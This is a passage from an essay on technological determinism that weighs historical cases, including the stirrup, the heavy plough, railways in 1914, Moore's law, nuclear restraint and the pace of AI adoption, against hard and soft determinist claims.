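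Klein and Kleinman therefore wanted to add structure to constructivism. They define structures as "rules of play" that give some people more resources and opportunities than others. Money was one such resource in the history of the bicycle. Labourers could not afford some of the earliest machines, so designers did not need to consider what labourers wanted. Road authorities began to take cyclists' complaints seriously once the cyclists included magistrates and police officials.

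Structure can also explain why a design never settles. In American defence procurement, many groups can demand changes to a weapon, so project managers keep adding features. Rosen's 1993 study *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* questions whether every design stabilises as the safety bicycle did. Klein and Kleinman report that Rosen traced the constant redesign of mountain bikes to flexible production systems that appeared in the mid-1970s. Companies that can change their models cheaply have less reason to settle on one design.

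None of this supports the hard autonomy claim, since the companies, rules and inequalities are all human arrangements. But it does weaken an inference readers might draw from the bicycle study, that most people had some choice about a technology because people negotiated its design. Klein and Kleinman mainly proposed concepts and applied them to other scholars' cases, without testing them on a new one. Still, the fluorescent lamp is a good example of a technology that a few companies could shape but that was nearly fixed for everyone else.

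They also rejected the view, common among constructivists, that technology and society form a "seamless web" which nobody should try to separate. They agreed that each shapes the other over time, but a researcher can still ask what is affecting what at a given moment. Testing a soft shaping claim requires this step, because the test compares what happens with and without a technology.

### Close studies and long trends

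The historian Thomas Misa noticed in 1988 that scholars' views of determinism depended on the scale of their work. Those who surveyed whole economies or long periods tended to find machines driving events, while those who studied particular firms or workplaces found people making choices instead. Misa later added that the first group also tends to assume that people act rationally and that arrangements serve some purpose, while the second pays more attention to confusion and accident. He recommended studying institutions of intermediate size, such as standards bodies and investment banks, where historians can see both the choices and the constraints.

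Constructivists could take this to mean that determinism is an illusion that disappears when historians look carefully. Dafoe disagreed, and used traffic jams and Boyle's law to explain why. In a jam, every car moves forward, but the jam moves backward as cars leave its front and others join its tail. A researcher who rode with one driver would see him decide when to brake and change lanes, and could easily miss the jam's backward movement.

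Boyle's law is about a gas at constant temperature. If P is its pressure and V its volume, then

P × V = constant.

Halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure, because the molecules hit each part of the container's walls twice as often. This holds however any particular molecule moves, and nobody could discover it by following one molecule. So if a close study finds no pattern, that is only weak evidence that there is none at a larger scale.

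Dafoe is right about the logic, but these examples show only that large-scale patterns can exist among freely moving parts, not that history contains such patterns. Boyle's law is reliable because a litre of air contains an enormous number of molecules, and their separate motions average out. People influence one another much more, so even a very large number of them may not produce a predictable result. If a million people chose independently between two technologies, each with a 60% chance of preferring A, the share choosing A would almost certainly be within a fraction of a percentage point of 60%. If they copied earlier users, as in Arthur's model, nearly all of them might end up with A, or nearly all with B.

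Unlike molecules, people can also learn about a pattern and change it. A road authority that sees a jam forming can lower the speed limit behind it, so fewer cars arrive at the tail and the jam shrinks. No single driver could do this. Traffic jams are therefore a good comparison for a soft form of determinism, in which each person faces real constraints that people can loosen together.

Pinch and Bijker called the bicycle's straight line of progress a "retrospective distortion", produced by historians who picked out the designs that led to the modern bicycle and dismissed the rest. A constructivist could reply to Dafoe that the longer trends he cites might come from the same kind of selection. One of his examples is faster transport. A chart of the highest speed at which passengers have ever travelled can only rise or stay level, because it records the best result so far. A chart of the fastest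 scheduled flight on sale would fall in 2003, when airlines retired Concorde, which flew at about twice the speed of sound.

This answer is strong against trends that a historian assembled from successes, but much weaker against trends that also cover failures. The time an ordinary traveller took to cross the Atlantic fell steeply between 1800 and 2000, whether or not Concorde is counted, and choosing a different set of famous ships and planes would not change that.

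Selection can distort close studies too. Pinch and Bijker deliberately studied disagreements about design because they expected interpretative flexibility to be clearer there. That is a sensible way to learn how people argue about technology, but not how often the outcome is open. Similarly, someone who studied only close elections would overestimate how often campaigns decide who wins. A fairer test would be to choose the technologies before knowing how contested they were, and then record how many had serious rivals, how long those rivals lasted, and whether separate societies settled on similar designs.

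### Why the idea survives

Most STS articles that give a verdict on technological determinism are critical of it. In a 2015 paper, Dafoe found 25 such articles, of which 19 (76%) were critical. This supports his complaint that the term is used mainly by critics. The count is small, though. If the 25 articles were a random sample from a larger literature, the critical share of that literature could plausibly be anywhere between about 57% and 88%.

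The count is also weak evidence about whether technology shapes society. Someone who writes about the effects of cars on suburbs may never use the word "determinism", and so would not appear among the 25. The critics may also have been rejecting different theories. An article that rejects fixed laws of history counts as critical even if its author thinks technology has large effects.

STS scholars spent decades attacking the theory that technology changes society in predictable, lawlike ways, which Bimber called nomological. In *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, Dotson (2015) doubts that anyone outside the popular media holds this theory, and suspects that much of the criticism was therefore misdirected. Even so, many citizens and politicians talk as though nobody could do much about new technology.

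Sally Wyatt tried to explain this in *Technological Determinism Is Dead; Long Live Technological Determinism* (2008), where she separated four kinds of determinism:

- Justificatory determinism is an argument that people use to get their way, as when a manager tells clerks that new software makes job losses unavoidable.
- Descriptive determinism is the theory that technology develops by itself and causes social change. STS scholars recognise it in other people's work and reject it.
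- Methodological determinism is a way of doing research that starts with the technologies a society has and asks what difference they make. It does not assume that they explain everything.
- Normative determinism is the separation of technology from political accountability, so that nobody has to answer for where it leads. It can happen when systems grow so large and complex that people no longer try to control them.

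Case studies like that of the bicycle are mainly evidence against descriptive determinism. They may embarrass a manager who makes a determinist argument, but he can keep using it as long as his clerks believe it. The clerks may well believe it, because most people encounter a technology only after others have finished designing it. Wyatt also thought that STS scholars depend on methodological determinism themselves, since they would have little reason to study technology if it made no difference to society. She called this the field's "guilty secret". She therefore wanted scholars to study how people use determinist ideas, and not just dismiss them as crude.

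Normative determinism is the most awkward kind for critics because it may be partly true of a society even if the descriptive theory is false. Dotson describes a vicious circle in which people who think they can only adapt to technology stop trying to govern it, which makes their belief partly true. In mid-twentieth-century America, for example, supporters of large-scale industrial agriculture used the word "agribusiness" to make it sound like the inevitable next stage of farming. Government policy shifted towards subsidizing corporations, and advocates of smaller, less chemically intensive farms still face the results.

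Hess agreed that such beliefs matter but thought Dotson gave them too much weight compared with money and organisation. Dotson had also written about the belief that companies should be free to innovate without asking permission. Hess argued that this belief spread partly because large corporations and conservative donors had built up think tanks and public relations firms. On that account, better histories of technology would not be enough to change people's minds. Hess also thought that in conflicts over making industry more sustainable, social movements often lack the resources to take on fossil-fuel companies and similar interests, and so need powerful allies such as small businesses, labour unions and the technology industry.

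## Has technology shifted historical outcomes as structural claims assume?

The constructivists mostly studied why people designed a machine one way rather than another. Other researchers have tested whether particular machines then changed society, and historians have checked nearly every step of Lynn White's argument about the stirrup.

### The stirrup

Hemming's *The Great Stirrup Controversy* retraces White's argument in *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962). White thought the Frankish ruler Charles Martel realised in the 730s what stirrups could do for a rider with a lance, shifted his army from foot soldiers to cavalry, and granted land to his warriors in return for service. In his account, this exchange became feudalism, and Martel's successors spread it over much of Europe.

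An argument of this kind holds only if every step is right. If it has five steps and each is 80% likely to be right, the whole argument has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵). Peter Sawyer attacked White's stirrup thesis in "Technical Determinism", a 1963 review he wrote with Rodney Hilton. In 1970, the historians D. A. Bullough and Bernard Bachrach examined the early medieval sources and found very little support for it.

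Later work further weakened the argument about stirrups. Pictures show no stirrups in western Europe until at least a century after the supposed change. The Anglo-Saxons knew about stirrups but did not use them at the Battle of Hastings in 1066, and Norman riders of that time still often threw their lances or stabbed overhand. Peter Connolly, an expert on the Roman army, rebuilt a four-horned Roman saddle, and the historian and horsewoman Ann Hyland tried one on her own horse. They showed that a rider could thrust with a heavy lance without stirrups.

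These findings weaken White's account more than the English counterexample does, since that example refutes only a hard claim. If stirrups were rare when the Franks began granting land for service, and riders could manage without them, there is little reason to think that stirrups made feudalism more likely even among the Franks. The case supports neither a hard nor a soft shaping claim. Hemming notes that historians still disagree about where feudal arrangements came from, and that a 2021 edition of a respected textbook repeats much of White's story.

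### The heavy plough

White's book also credited the heavy plough with the growth of population and towns in northern Europe. Hilton, who wrote the other half of the 1963 review, worried that population growth might instead have led farmers to adopt the plough.

The older scratch plough worked well on the light soils of the Mediterranean but poorly on wet clay. The heavy plough has a curved board that turns the cut earth over, which buries weeds and leaves ridges that help the field drain. It also saved farmers from having to plough each field a second time crosswise.

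In *The Heavy Plough and the Agricultural Revolution in Medieval Europe*, Andersen, Jensen and Skovsgaard (2013) used these differences to test White's idea on 268 European regions between 500 and 1300. They took the year 1000 as the approximate date when the plough became common. If it mattered, regions with a lot of fertile clay should have grown faster than other regions after that date, but not before. The estimate is a difference between two differences:

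effect = (growth in clay regions) − (growth in other regions),

where growth is the change from before 1000 to after it. This answers Hilton's objection fairly well, because the clay formed thousands of years earlier and no medieval population boom could have put it there.

Andersen and colleagues estimated that the plough accounted for 14.3% of the increase in city density and 7.7% of the increase in population density between 900 and 1300. They also ran the test with land suitable for potatoes, which Europeans did not yet have, and found no significant effect. This makes it less likely that good farmland did better for some reason other than the plough.

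The effect looks much larger in Denmark, where an estimate based on the founding dates of towns in 25 historical counties attributes 70.6% of urbanisation to the plough. Denmark has a lot of clay, and the Danish data include many small towns that the European data leave out. The published version, *The heavy plow and the agricultural revolution in Medieval Europe* (2016), puts the Danish result first.

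The weakest part of the study is its data. Nobody knows which farmers owned heavy ploughs, so the study uses soil as a proxy, and the date of 1000 is disputed. The European measure of urbanisation counts cities regardless of size. Population figures for this period are partly guesswork, and the population result lost statistical significance once Andersen and colleagues allowed for the similarity of neighbouring regions, though the result for cities remained significant.

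Still, this is good evidence for a soft shaping claim, though a modest one, since about nine-tenths of Europe's growth had other causes. The study doesn't test White's larger idea that the plough created the medieval manor, or whether the plough made peasants more cooperative by forcing them to share oxen.

### Iron, cavalry and large states

Competition between societies is central to Dafoe's theory, and Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) tested a related idea on a much larger scale in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*. They used Seshat, a database of historical societies, to study why states became larger and more complex. Their data cover 373 societies in 35 parts of the world, from 9600 BCE to 1900 CE. They measured each society's size, the number of levels in its hierarchies and the specialisation of its government.

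They then compared 17 possible predictors, including irrigation, trade, public works, class divisions, human sacrifice and belief in punishing gods. Each model uses conditions in one century to predict a society in the next, so a cause has to come before its effect. After trying more than 100,000 combinations, they found the spread of iron weapons and cavalry to be the strongest predictor of all three measures (p < 0.000001). Agriculture also mattered. The best models that combined agriculture with trade, public works and similar functions fitted much worse.

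For size, their equation is

Sₜ₊₁ = −0.24 + 1.2Sₜ − 0.04Sₜ² + 0.10A + 0.00002L + 0.16M,

plus random error. S is size on a scale where one unit means a tenfold increase, A is farm productivity, L is the number of years since farming began, and M runs from 0 to 2 as iron and cavalry arrive. Their arrival adds 0.32 to S in the first century, which roughly doubles a society's size. If a society had been stable at S = 5 and nothing else changed, the equation would eventually settle near 6.3, making it about nineteen times larger. In the major regions of Eurasia, empires of more than three million square kilometres appeared three or four centuries after cavalry did.

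Turchin and colleagues argue that large states did not produce these weapons. Stateless people on the steppe north of the Black Sea invented mounted warfare, which spread from there. *Rise of the war machines*, another study based on Seshat, found that world population, links between regions, iron and horse riding predicted advances in military technology, while the size and government of individual states played no major role.

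But if cavalry spread from a single source, its arrival in many places is partly one event counted many times. Anything else that spread along the same routes at the same time, but is missing from the database, could produce a similar pattern. There is also some doubt about what the study measures. It uses a second military variable, the variety of a society's weapons and armour, to represent the intensity of warfare. This variable was a weaker predictor, and if it works as intended, it shows that war helped to build states, not that weapons did.

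Historians have also criticised Seshat's data. Slingerland, Monroe and colleagues, in *Historians Respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)*, rechecked its entries on religion for 12 Chinese societies and found that fewer than a third matched experts' entries. In one region, 110 data points came from 16 independent observations, because research assistants had copied earlier entries forward. Whitehouse, Turchin and colleagues (2020) replied in *A New Era in the Study of Global History Is Born*. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026), in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, report on the paper that began the dispute. Its authors retracted it in 2021 after critics showed that it had treated missing evidence about gods as evidence that people did not believe in them. Correcting this error reversed the paper's result.

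The military entries are probably more reliable, because weapons leave better archaeological evidence than beliefs do. Turchin and colleagues also handled missing values differently, by running the analysis with many plausible values in their place. But Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos found that Turchin was an author of over a third of the 127 works they reviewed in this field, so outsiders still need to test the result with different data.

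It gives provisional support to a soft claim about trends lasting centuries. Tokugawa Japan is also consistent with this claim, because its rulers had little reason to improve their guns during the long peace. Farming clearly did not have a hard effect on the size of states, since in 23% of the regions where it was common by 500 BCE, no state reached 100,000 square kilometres before 1500.

### Railways and the war of 1914

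To illustrate structural risk, Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the railway timetables of 1914, which belong to a much shorter episode. They describe a disputed reading in which the railways contributed to both the outbreak and the scope of the First World War.

The historian A. J. P. Taylor gave this argument its best-known form when he wrote in 1963 that railway timetables had imposed the First World War on Europe's statesmen. He developed the idea in *War by Time-Table* (1969). Most soldiers in a continental army were reservists, who had to leave their jobs, collect their equipment and reach the frontier within a couple of weeks. Staff officers spent years working out which train would carry which unit over which bridge. If a government changed the plan halfway, its soldiers might arrive in one place and their guns and horses in another. If it started late, it might face a complete enemy army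 while half its own was still on trains.

Germany had the least time to spare. Its generals expected to fight France and Russia together, and hoped to beat France in about six weeks, before Russia's slower army was ready. Each day that Russia mobilised while Germany waited left less time to beat France. German troops also had to seize the Belgian city of Liège and its railway lines almost immediately. Other countries could mobilise and wait at the frontier, but German mobilisation led straight to an attack.

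Two moments in the crisis seem to fit Taylor's account. On 29 July 1914 Tsar Nicholas II approved general mobilisation, then withdrew the order that evening after a telegram from the German emperor, Wilhelm II. Nicholas wanted to mobilise only against Austria-Hungary, but his generals warned that an improvised partial mobilisation would wreck any later one against Germany, and he gave in the next day. On 1 August Wilhelm briefly believed that Britain would keep France out of the war, and asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east, but Moltke told him it was impossible.

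The political scientist Marc Trachtenberg challenged this reading in "The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914" (1990–91). He argued that the leaders knew what mobilisation meant and that the timetables did not take the decision away from them. On his account, Russian ministers understood that general mobilisation would almost certainly bring war with Germany, and they ordered it because they had come to think war was unavoidable anyway.

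The German timetable was also less rigid than Moltke claimed. The general staff kept updating a plan for deploying mainly in the east until 1913. After the war Hermann von Staab, who had run the staff's railway section, wrote a book arguing that his trains could have redirected the army to the east. Some of the rigidity therefore came from the generals' decision to stop updating the eastern plan, and they could have decided otherwise with the same railways.

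Other decisions did not follow from the timetables. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, although its chief of staff did not expect to be able to attack until about 12 August. Germany had promised to support Austria-Hungary in early July, before anyone was mobilising. Austria-Hungary and Russia had the same railways in the winter of 1912–13, when both strengthened their forces near the frontier during a Balkan war and then stood them down. The railways therefore did not make war certain, so a hard determinist claim about them fails.

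A narrower version of the argument still holds despite these objections. Once leaders thought war was likely, the speed of railways made waiting more dangerous, which left less time for diplomacy in the last days of July. If Trachtenberg is right, the leaders under this pressure already expected to fight, so it probably explains more about when the war began than why.

Railways may have had a larger effect before the crisis. France lent Russia money to build lines towards the German border, and "War by Timetable? The Railway Race before 1914" (Stevenson, 1999) traces this competition. German generals could see that in a few years Russia would mobilise much faster and Germany's war plan would no longer work. Moltke had already said in December 1912 that war was inevitable and "the sooner the better". The new railways gave him a reason to prefer war in 1914 to war in 1917, even if they worked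 exactly as intended.

The claim about the war's scope is even safer, because no country could have fed and supplied armies of millions for four years by horse and cart. The claim about its outbreak is a soft determinist one. Most of the evidence is consistent with it, but nobody can measure how much the speed of the trains mattered, because we can't observe how July 1914 would have gone with slower ones.

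### When attack is easier than defence

Political scientists have tried to turn such stories into a general theory. In "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978), Robert Jervis started from the problem that when one state arms to protect itself, its neighbours feel less safe. He thought the problem was worst when attack was easier than defence and when nobody could tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask the same two questions about AI, and they worry that states will feel more pressure to hack each other's networks before a crisis.

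Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann proposed a way to measure this "offence-defence balance" in 1998:

balance = cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory / cost of the defender's forces.

Suppose the balance is 3. If a neighbour spends another 30 on its army, a defender can restore its safety by spending 10. If new weapons lower the balance to 0.8, the defender must spend 37.5 to offset the same 30. Each state then has to outspend the other to feel secure. The new weapons make war more likely even though neither state's aims have changed, because a state that wants only to be left alone may decide to strike first.

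Stephen Van Evera, a leading defender of the theory, studied ancient China as well as Europe and the United States since 1789. He concluded in 1998 that war was more common when leaders thought conquest was easy. But his measure of the balance includes geography, alliances, military doctrine and popular support for governments as well as technology, so his results could be correct even if weapons contributed very little.

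The First World War fits the theory poorly. Machine guns, barbed wire and quick-firing artillery inflicted extremely heavy losses on attackers, so the balance favoured defence and should have discouraged war. Van Evera and Jack Snyder answered in 1984 that Europe's generals wrongly believed in attack, and called this belief a "cult of the offensive". Such beliefs may have contributed to the war, but it is hard to call the war an effect of the technology when the weapons actually favoured defence.

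The balance between offence and defence is difficult to measure, even in hindsight. In 1940 German tanks helped to defeat France in six weeks, although France and its allies had roughly as many tanks. In 1943 German tanks failed against deep Soviet defences at Kursk. A single figure for how tanks affect the balance would leave out the differences in training, planning and terrain between these battles.

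### Political aims and new weapons

Keir Lieber tested the theory in *War and the Engineers* (2005) by asking how new technology affected the offense-defense balance and whether leaders acted on it. His cases were railways, new nineteenth-century artillery and small arms, tanks, and nuclear weapons. He concluded that the balance explained little about when states went to war and that political ambition explained much more. Hitler, for instance, wanted to expand long before anyone had shown what massed tanks could do. Lieber also rejected the "cult of the offensive", arguing that German leaders in 1914 knew an attack would be costly and might lead to a long war.

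Walton (2019) argues in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* that military historians have mostly ignored the debate about determinism and can slip into determinist explanations without noticing, especially when they write about "revolutions in military affairs". This is a reason to take Lieber's scepticism seriously.

However, four technologies are a small sample, and Lieber's method is better at explaining wars that happened than wars that did not. Leaders who drop an attack early because they see it would fail may leave little record of having considered it. Lieber's findings are strong evidence against one mechanism, but technology can also affect war without making attack easier. Russia's new railways would have helped it defend itself, yet they frightened German generals into thinking that time was against them.

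In "Emerging Technology and Intra-War Escalation Risks", Caitlin Talmadge (2019) asked whether new weapons make a conventional war more likely to turn nuclear. Drawing on the Cold War, she argued that technology more often helps governments do what they already want than pushes them into escalation. In the 1980s, for example, the US Navy planned to hunt Soviet missile submarines from the start of a conventional war, which might have led Soviet leaders to fear for their nuclear forces. The plan depended on good sonar and quiet submarines, but also on the Navy wanting to carry it out. Similarly, some planners wanted to attack Soviet silos before US missiles were accurate enough to hit them.

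This is a serious objection to anyone who treats new weapons as the starting point of a crisis. It is compatible with a soft shaping claim, though, as some invented figures show. Suppose 40% of governments would like to threaten a rival's nuclear forces during a conventional war. Such a war has a 10% chance of turning nuclear if they do, and a 2% chance if they don't. Without the necessary technology, the risk is 2% whatever they want. With it, the average risk is

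0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2% = 5.2%.

Political aims explain which governments run the higher risk, but the technology has still more than doubled the average risk. Talmadge's argument matters most for choosing a remedy, because a government that gave up the political aim could keep its submarines and reduce its risk to 2% again.

Nuclear weapons are probably the best candidate for a military technology with a very large effect. A state that attacks a nuclear power risks destruction even if its army wins, and the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a full-scale war with each other. Lieber replied that the two governments kept competing for nuclear superiority, as if deterrence had settled much less than the theory predicts. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that memories of the Second World War would have kept the peace anyway. A soft claim seems more likely than not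 here, but the size of the effect is unknown because there was no comparable Cold War without nuclear weapons. Even nuclear weapons do not support a hard claim, because nuclear-armed states have still fought each other. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear bombs.

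## Can societies stop, delay or redirect a technology?

India and Pakistan chose to test nuclear bombs in 1998, while Japan, Germany and several other countries that could build a bomb have never built one. If the hard autonomy claim is true, such choices affect only who has a technology and when, because the technology would have arrived whatever people wanted.

### Inventions with several inventors

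Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz independently developed calculus, and Carl Wilhelm Scheele and Joseph Priestley independently discovered oxygen. The sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, relied largely on a list of 148 such cases. They concluded that nobody can know an invention in advance, but that it becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any one inventor.

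The technology writer Kelly (2010) suggests that if history ran again, much the same inventions might appear in much the same order. He cites the psychologist Dean Simonton, who studied Ogburn and Thomas's list and found that the inventors looked almost interchangeable. *Progression of the Inevitable* also cites a count of 23 people who invented incandescent bulbs before Edison, but concedes that a convincing proof of inevitability would require running history more than once.

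A list of simultaneous inventions leaves out the inventions that nobody made. Suppose a thousand inventions are possible in some period, and each of a thousand inventors makes one of them at random. About 264 of the inventions would have two or more inventors, more than Ogburn and Thomas found, but about 368 would have none. Simultaneous invention can therefore be common even if people miss a third of what they could have invented.

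The inventors on the list also lived in societies that wanted similar things. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* calls discoveries "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. Social needs influence what investigators work on, so a society that paid nobody to study a problem might wait a long time for the solution.

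Ogburn and Thomas's list is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. If Edison had remained a telegraph operator, someone else would have sold people electric lamps. This resembles the robustness claim, with inventors in place of companies. The list is much weaker evidence about what would happen if many people made different choices together.

### Moore's law as prediction and plan

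In 1965 Gordon Moore was director of research at the chip manufacturer Fairchild Semiconductor. According to *Moore's Regula*, he observed that the most profitable number of components on a chip had doubled about every year since 1959, and predicted that this would continue for ten years. In one form or another, the doubling continued for almost half a century.

In *Moore's Law and Technological Determinism*, the historian of computing Ceruzzi (2005) interpreted this record as an example of technological determinism. The doubling described by Moore's Law continued through recessions, wars and changes of management, roughly as a hard determinist would expect.

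But the chip industry also used Moore's law as a plan. Mollick (2006) describes the law as the leading example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies turned its predictions into production goals and then met them. Intel, which Moore co-founded, organised its production around the law, and experts from across the industry drew up a shared "roadmap" of what chips would require over about fifteen years. A new generation of chips needs new machines, materials and design software at the same time. Each supplier had good reason to meet the roadmap's dates because it expected the others to do so. MacKenzie had explained the steady improvement in missile accuracy in a similar way.

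The law was also less exact than its name suggests. People have put the doubling time at one year, eighteen months or two years. Over a decade, these rates would multiply the number of components by 1,024, about 100 and 32, respectively. Mollick thought praise for the law's accuracy was odd, given its history.

Still, a shared plan cannot fully explain Moore's law, since aircraft manufacturers could not have doubled the speed of their planes every two years by agreeing on a roadmap. For decades, smaller transistors made chips faster and cheaper, so customers would pay for each new generation and companies could afford to develop the next. Misa (2019) examines Moore's law between 1975 and 2005 and looks for a middle ground between constructivism and determinism, in which social and economic structures favour some technologies over others. This middle ground fits the evidence better than either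 extreme. Physics made the doubling possible, but companies had to pay for it and could have paid for slower progress, although a company that slowed down alone would probably have lost customers.

### Temptation and restraint

A technology may find few users even if its invention was inevitable. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between researchers inventing a method, companies turning it into products, and people deciding whether to adopt them. Wider use may then require changes to organisations, laws and habits. People can halt the process at any of these steps. Conversely, a technology that nobody was bound to invent may be very hard to refuse once a rival has it.

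The research group AI Impacts looked for cases in which people refused a technology. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines a resisted temptation as a case in which somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but did not pursue it, because of harms that would not fall directly on them. This excludes a company that drops a product because it would lose money. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, also by AI Impacts, lists three cases the group has investigated and others it has not, such as genetic engineering of humans.

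The first case is geoengineering by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the Earth. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that it could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion, yet climate scientists and activists have prevented most experiments. Critics object that nobody has shown the technology to be safe, but nobody can show this without experiments. Scientific norms can also change quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on the subject in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years.

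The second case is nuclear power. Italy banned it, Germany decided to close its reactors, and safety rules in the United States made construction ten times as expensive, according to AI Impacts. Restraint then became easier to maintain, because engineers usually learn to build a technology more cheaply as they build more of it, and building less slows that learning. If each doubling of total output cuts the cost by 20%, five doublings would reduce a cost of 100 to about 33, but a technology that stopped after one doubling would still cost 80. The momentum that Thomas Hughes saw in growing systems can also work against a technology.

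The third case is human challenge trials, in which researchers could have tested covid vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers. AI Impacts thinks this might have brought vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. But the first such trial for a covid vaccine took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials. Regulators and ethics boards can expect blame if they approve a trial that goes badly, and little credit if it goes well.

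A technology that would greatly benefit society may only slightly tempt the people deciding whether to pursue it. Pfizer, for example, could not have charged the public for every life that an earlier vaccine would have saved. AI Impacts says that uncertainty about who would have captured the value is the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation.

Competition was also fairly weak in all three cases. A country that cools the planet also cools it for its rivals. Italy could give up reactors and buy electricity from France, and expensive power did not put it at risk of conquest by its neighbours. Vaccine companies did compete, but the same regulators supervised their trials, so a company that held back did not have to fear that a rival would ignore the rules. The cases refute the hard determinist claim that people always adopt a valuable technology, but, like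 the neglect of military guns in Tokugawa Japan, they are weak evidence about what people do under heavy pressure from rivals.

Human cloning has the same limitation. Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult's cell. Many countries then banned the cloning of babies, and nobody has since produced credible evidence of a cloned child. But Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs, and parents who wanted a child usually had safer ways to have one. Governments also had little military reason to clone people, because cloned soldiers would have taken about eighteen years to grow up and would have had no obvious advantage over ordinary recruits.

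Biological weapons are a harder test because military rivals had them. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, partly because the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. His decision shows that a great power can give up a weapon during an intense rivalry, at least when it has another that serves much the same purpose. A 1972 treaty banned biological weapons but did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built up an enormous programme of its own. A promise to give up a weapon may therefore achieve little if no one can check that it is kept.

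### Could people uninvent the bomb?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that nuclear weapons could be uninvented, contrary to what people often say. They found, from the history of the weapons and the recollections of their designers, that tacit knowledge was crucial to designing them. Tacit knowledge is skill that people hold and cannot fully put into words, equations or diagrams. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, this knowledge would disappear with them. A later government would then have to reinvent the bomb to some extent, and could not simply copy it.

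The United States temporarily lost the ability to make a classified warhead material codenamed Fogbank. Its factories stopped making the material around 1989. When officials wanted more about ten years later, few of the people who had made it remained and the records were incomplete. Engineers spent years learning to make it again, even though they had the old warheads to examine.

MacKenzie and Spinardi said that losing tacit knowledge would uninvent the bomb only in a qualified sense. Anyone repeating the work of the 1940s would already know that a bomb can work, which the original scientists did not, and published physics would save them more time. The loss would therefore delay a new bomb but not rule it out. A delay of some years could still be valuable if inspectors had a good chance of discovering the project in that time.

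*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of skill as one part of "unmaking" a nuclear weapons complex, along with dismantling its institutions and supplies and changing what the weapons mean to people. Common Dreams' *Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons* argues that people need not forget a technology to abandon it. Physicists once seriously proposed digging harbours with hydrogen bombs, and although anyone can still read about the idea, nobody uses it.

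A method of digging harbours is much easier to give up than a nuclear deterrent, though, because a country doesn't have to worry that its enemies will go on using a bad way to dig. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs around 1990, as the wars on its borders were ending and its government was preparing to give up white rule. States that still fear each other have not been willing to let their last weapons designers retire, so they would have to solve the problem of competition before they could uninvent the bomb.

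### Do institutions set the pace of AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between the invention of AI and its adoption. They reject technological determinism and expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings, the work and staff training, nearly forty years after Edison's first power station.

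Safety concerns slow adoption further. Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool had performed well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so that part of its prediction was little help when the doctor hadn't yet noticed the infection. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to move slowly. Even where mistakes matter less, people take time to change their habits. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but it assisted only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

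Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies race. They point out that American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once competed by neglecting safety, and that regulation ended these races by making companies pay for the harm they caused. Such regulation had the same effect as the penalty in the two-developer market. They also note that Waymo, a careful self-driving company, did better than Cruise and Uber, and they think its safety record contributed to its success. That is plausible, since regulators revoked Cruise's licence, but a few companies in one industry are a small sample. Narayanan and Kapoor describe social media as a case where this kind of regulation failed, because it is hard to prove which harms a recommendation algorithm caused.

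Narayanan and Kapoor expect less racing between countries because accidents mostly harm the country that allows them. States raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. This comparison applies only to civilian uses, and they explicitly exclude military AI, where Dafoe's theory predicts the strongest pressure to compete.

Data from 2026 partly support them. Kapoor and Narayanan cite average economic growth and American unemployment below 5% in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. Large companies are adopting AI quite quickly, but the benefits are spreading more slowly, as they did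 with electric motors.

Slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a criminal can use AI to attack a hospital's computers even if the hospital has not reorganised its work around AI. *Lab vs. Life* compares their account with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation inside its laboratory. If that is possible, the caution of hospitals and factories would do little to prevent it. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that progress depends on feedback from real use, so they disagree with the scenario partly about how much a company can learn inside its laboratory.

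Kapoor and Narayanan are pessimistic about whether governments can keep dangerous AI from spreading. Bomb-makers need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, whereas the main techniques for building AI are well known. They estimate that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, and write that dangerous capabilities will "inevitably become widely available". This is close to a hard autonomy claim about invention, though they reject determinism about its effects. They want governments to prepare for these capabilities, for example by helping hospitals and schools find weaknesses in their software before attackers do. That would redirect AI towards defence without trying to stop it.

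### Company pauses and a halt across the field

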